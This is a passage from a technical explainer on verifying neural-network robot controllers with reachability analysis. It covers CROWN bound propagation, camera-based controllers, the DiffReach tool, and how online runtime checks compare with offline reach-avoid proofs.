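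Now suppose the program has to prove this for every starting position up to $w$ = 30 centimetres from the line. The simplest method calculates a lowest and a highest output for each neuron. Both neurons can output anything from 0 to $w$, so the command lies between $-4w$ and $4w$. These bounds don't show which command goes with which position, so the program has to allow for a robot at the right-hand edge that moves further right. The calculated set of possible positions grows by 20% in each period and extends 11.5 metres to each side of the line after one second.

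Bound propagation keeps the connection by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. For an input $z$ between $-w$ and $w$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}z + \tfrac{1}{2}w.$$

Putting these lines into the formula for the network gives

$$-4y - 2w \;\le\; u \;\le\; -4y + 2w.$$

After 0.05 seconds, the new position is $0.8y$ with an error of at most $0.1w$, so the robot is at most $0.9w$ from the line. After 20 periods, the set extends 3.6 centimetres to each side. That is ten times too wide, but still easily narrow enough to prove that the robot stays in the corridor.

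CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, does the same for deep networks. It works backwards from the output to the input, so the lines it chooses in one layer account for the later layers. The computation grows polynomially with the number of neurons, not exponentially. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, tighten the bounds further by enclosing a neuron's function between quadratic curves that hold only over the range of inputs the neuron can receive. They tested this only on networks, without a robot in the loop.

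An online check has an advantage here because its starting set is small. If the sensors place the robot between 28 and 32 centimetres to the left, one neuron is on and the other is off throughout that set, so the network is a single straight line there and the bounds are exact. They stay exact for the whole second because the robot never crosses the centre line.

The same applies to smooth networks. Xie and Alanwar studied sigmoid gates, which blend smoothly from one controller to another, and derived a limit on how wide a set a Taylor polynomial can handle. For a gate with sharpness parameter $\tau$, the polynomial fails at any degree if the set extends further from its centre than

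$$\sqrt{m^2 + \pi^2\tau^2},$$

where $m$ is the distance from the centre of the set to the switching point. With $\tau = 0.05$, the limit is 0.157 at the switching point and 1.01 when the centre is 1 away from it. An offline starting set that extends 0.5 to each side of the switching point is therefore out of reach for a Taylor method, while an online one that extends 0.05 is not. Their Chebyshev polynomials have no such limit, though wider sets need polynomials of higher degree.

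### Why a camera network resists

The corridor network received the robot's position directly, but the racing car's camera network receives an image, so the program would have to work out every image the camera could record from every state in the set. Musau and colleagues wanted to include their networks in the prediction but did not know how to generate the images.

Giving each pixel a range of brightness loses too much information. Suppose the camera covers 60 degrees with 100 columns of pixels, and the car's heading is uncertain by ±0.05 radians. The edge between a dark wall and a bright floor can then lie anywhere in a band about ten columns wide. If each pixel in the band may independently be dark or bright, the program has to include checkerboards and other patterns that no camera would record, and the network may respond to them with almost any steering angle.

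Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, track how the pixels depend on the state. Their program divides the scene into objects, such as the two links of a swinging arm, and models how each moves in the image as the state changes. For every pixel, it computes two linear functions of the arm's angles that bound the brightness. It then overlays the objects, passes the bounds through the network to get a range of commands, and uses that range to predict the next set of states.

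The method produced useful sets several steps ahead for three simulated control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging a pendulum and swinging a two-link arm. On a computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, bounding the 100-by-100-pixel images for a single time step took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the pole and 26 for the arm. Predicting one second ahead for a robot with 20 commands a second needs 20 such steps, which would take between one and a half and nine minutes, while the racing car's check must finish within 25 milliseconds.

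Besides running fast enough, the program needs to know which pixels belong to which object and exactly how the object moves in the image. A simulator provides this information, but a laboratory also has shadows, reflections and motion blur. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real robots would need further guarantees about the difference between simulated and real images. Other researchers train a second neural network to generate images from states, but these images may differ from the real ones, so the result may not be a true over-approximation.

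A network that takes laser readings is an intermediate case. A program can calculate the nine distances from the car's position and a map of the walls. But a beam that passes close to the edge of a cone may hit either the cone or the wall behind it, so one reading may jump between, say, 1 metre and 4 metres within the set. The program also needs the map for the whole predicted path. Including the network in the computation therefore makes the check depend again on the network's size, a sensor model and known surroundings, which the held-command check avoided.

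### Fast tools with a network in the computation

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool that can handle networks quickly enough for planning during operation. DiffReach describes each set as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. In the corridor example, "$0.8y$ with an error of at most $0.1w$" is a simple Taylor model.

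At the start of each control period, DiffReach uses CROWN to bound the network's command over the current set of possible states. It then propagates the set through the plant's equations, holding the command fixed until the next period. Earlier tools turned the set into a box before passing it to the network, which discarded the relations between the state variables. DiffReach keeps them because CROWN's linear bounds have the same form as a linear Taylor model.

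The array sizes are fixed in advance, so a graphics card can process many sets at once. For one quadrotor with 12 state variables, DiffReach took 0.14 seconds. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, it took 0.20 seconds to cover two seconds of motion, and the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as those found by dense sampling. For an arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computed region that its tip could reach was almost twice as wide as the sampled one.

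Reachability over long horizons remains difficult. In tests of a quadrotor with a neural controller, the computed reachable sets were 1.9 times as large by volume as sampled ones at the shortest horizon and 18.6 times as large at five times that horizon. These figures exclude the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the starting ranges of the tilt and heading angles into eight parts reduced this share to 24%. These results favour the online approach, because a check that restarts from a new measurement every few milliseconds can use a short horizon.

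Shen and Chou also ran the tool during a hardware experiment in which a Kuka robot arm pushed a T-shaped block around a forbidden region. The program planned about ten times a second, or five with an extra refinement step. The motion of a pushed block depends on friction and contact, which are hard to describe with equations, so Shen and Chou trained a network to predict the block's next position from the present state and the planned action. The online computation used this network as the plant model, and a separate neural controller carried out the plan. Shen and Chou used the reachable sets that include a neural controller for training, not for checking the arm online.

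When the plant model is learned, CROWN bounds the network's predictions, which may differ from the block's real motion. If the network predicts that a push moves the block 10 centimetres but the block moves 12, it may leave its predicted set. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply to the learned model, and they suggest adding error bounds calibrated on recorded data, which would make the guarantees statistical.

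The planner also treats safety as a penalty, which it adds to the score of any plan whose reachable sets enter the forbidden region. It then picks the plan with the lowest total score, even if every sampled plan enters the region. Shen and Chou don't describe a stored fallback for that case. They tested the arm qualitatively and didn't report a failure rate.

The training method may be as useful for onboard checks as the planner. Shen and Chou add the width of the reachable sets to the training loss, so the network learns behaviour that is easy to bound. In their tests, this made the sets much smaller and the network's performance only slightly worse. A network trained this way might trigger fewer false alarms in an online check that predicts the network's commands.

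All of DiffReach's results come from an RTX 4090, a desktop card that can draw 450 watts. A prediction by immrax, the toolbox of Harapanahalli and colleagues, would fit the racing car's time budget only if the car's processor were at most 2.3 times slower than the desktop processor they used, and the car's processor is probably slower than that. In the 2026 competition, immrax also treated each network as updating its command continuously, whereas a robot's controller updates at intervals, so the proofs apply to a slightly different control loop. The other three tools in the competition also ran on a server. The checks that have run on embedded computers, on the racing car and the two drones, predicted motion under a command held constant or a hand-written backup controller.

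It is also unclear how much a robot would gain from predicting its network's commands. A check that covers one control period of the network's command, followed by braking, already avoids most of the held-command problem without analysing the network. Prediction helps mainly if it lets the check look further ahead. The program could then detect a problem a few seconds early and slow the robot gently, or prove that the network itself brings the robot to a safe state, so that no switch to the fallback is needed.

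### Replacement, complement or weaker promise

Musau and colleagues present online checking as a way to avoid analysing the network. This is justified for collision avoidance if engineers have verified the fallback, the plant model and the timing. Their own car did not yet meet these conditions because its fallback was unverified.

The online check, however, establishes only that the robot stays out of the unsafe set. Akinwande and colleagues also prove that the robot reaches its goal from every starting state in the given set, a combination they call reach–avoid properties. A delivery robot that braked at the first doorway and never moved again would pass every online check. Its engineers could measure how often it completes a delivery, but they would have no proof that it will.

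How much this matters depends on whether the stronger offline proof is available. For a small network that receives the exact state, engineers can prove in minutes or hours that a simple car reaches its goal, at least from one small set of starting states. No such proof exists yet for a camera network on a real track, so the choice there is between an online check and testing alone.

The two approaches can also be combined, as they already are in any robot with a verified fallback. Engineers could also store the sets from an offline proof on the robot. In the car benchmark, 50 boxes with four variables each take 400 numbers. In every control period, the program would test whether the measured state lies in the stored box for that moment. If it does, the offline proof still applies, including the guarantee that the car reaches its goal, provided that the engineers computed each box from the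 whole of the previous one. If a gust or a new obstacle invalidates the proof, the robot relies on the online check and the fallback. It then remains safe but loses the guarantee of reaching its goal until it enters another verified set.
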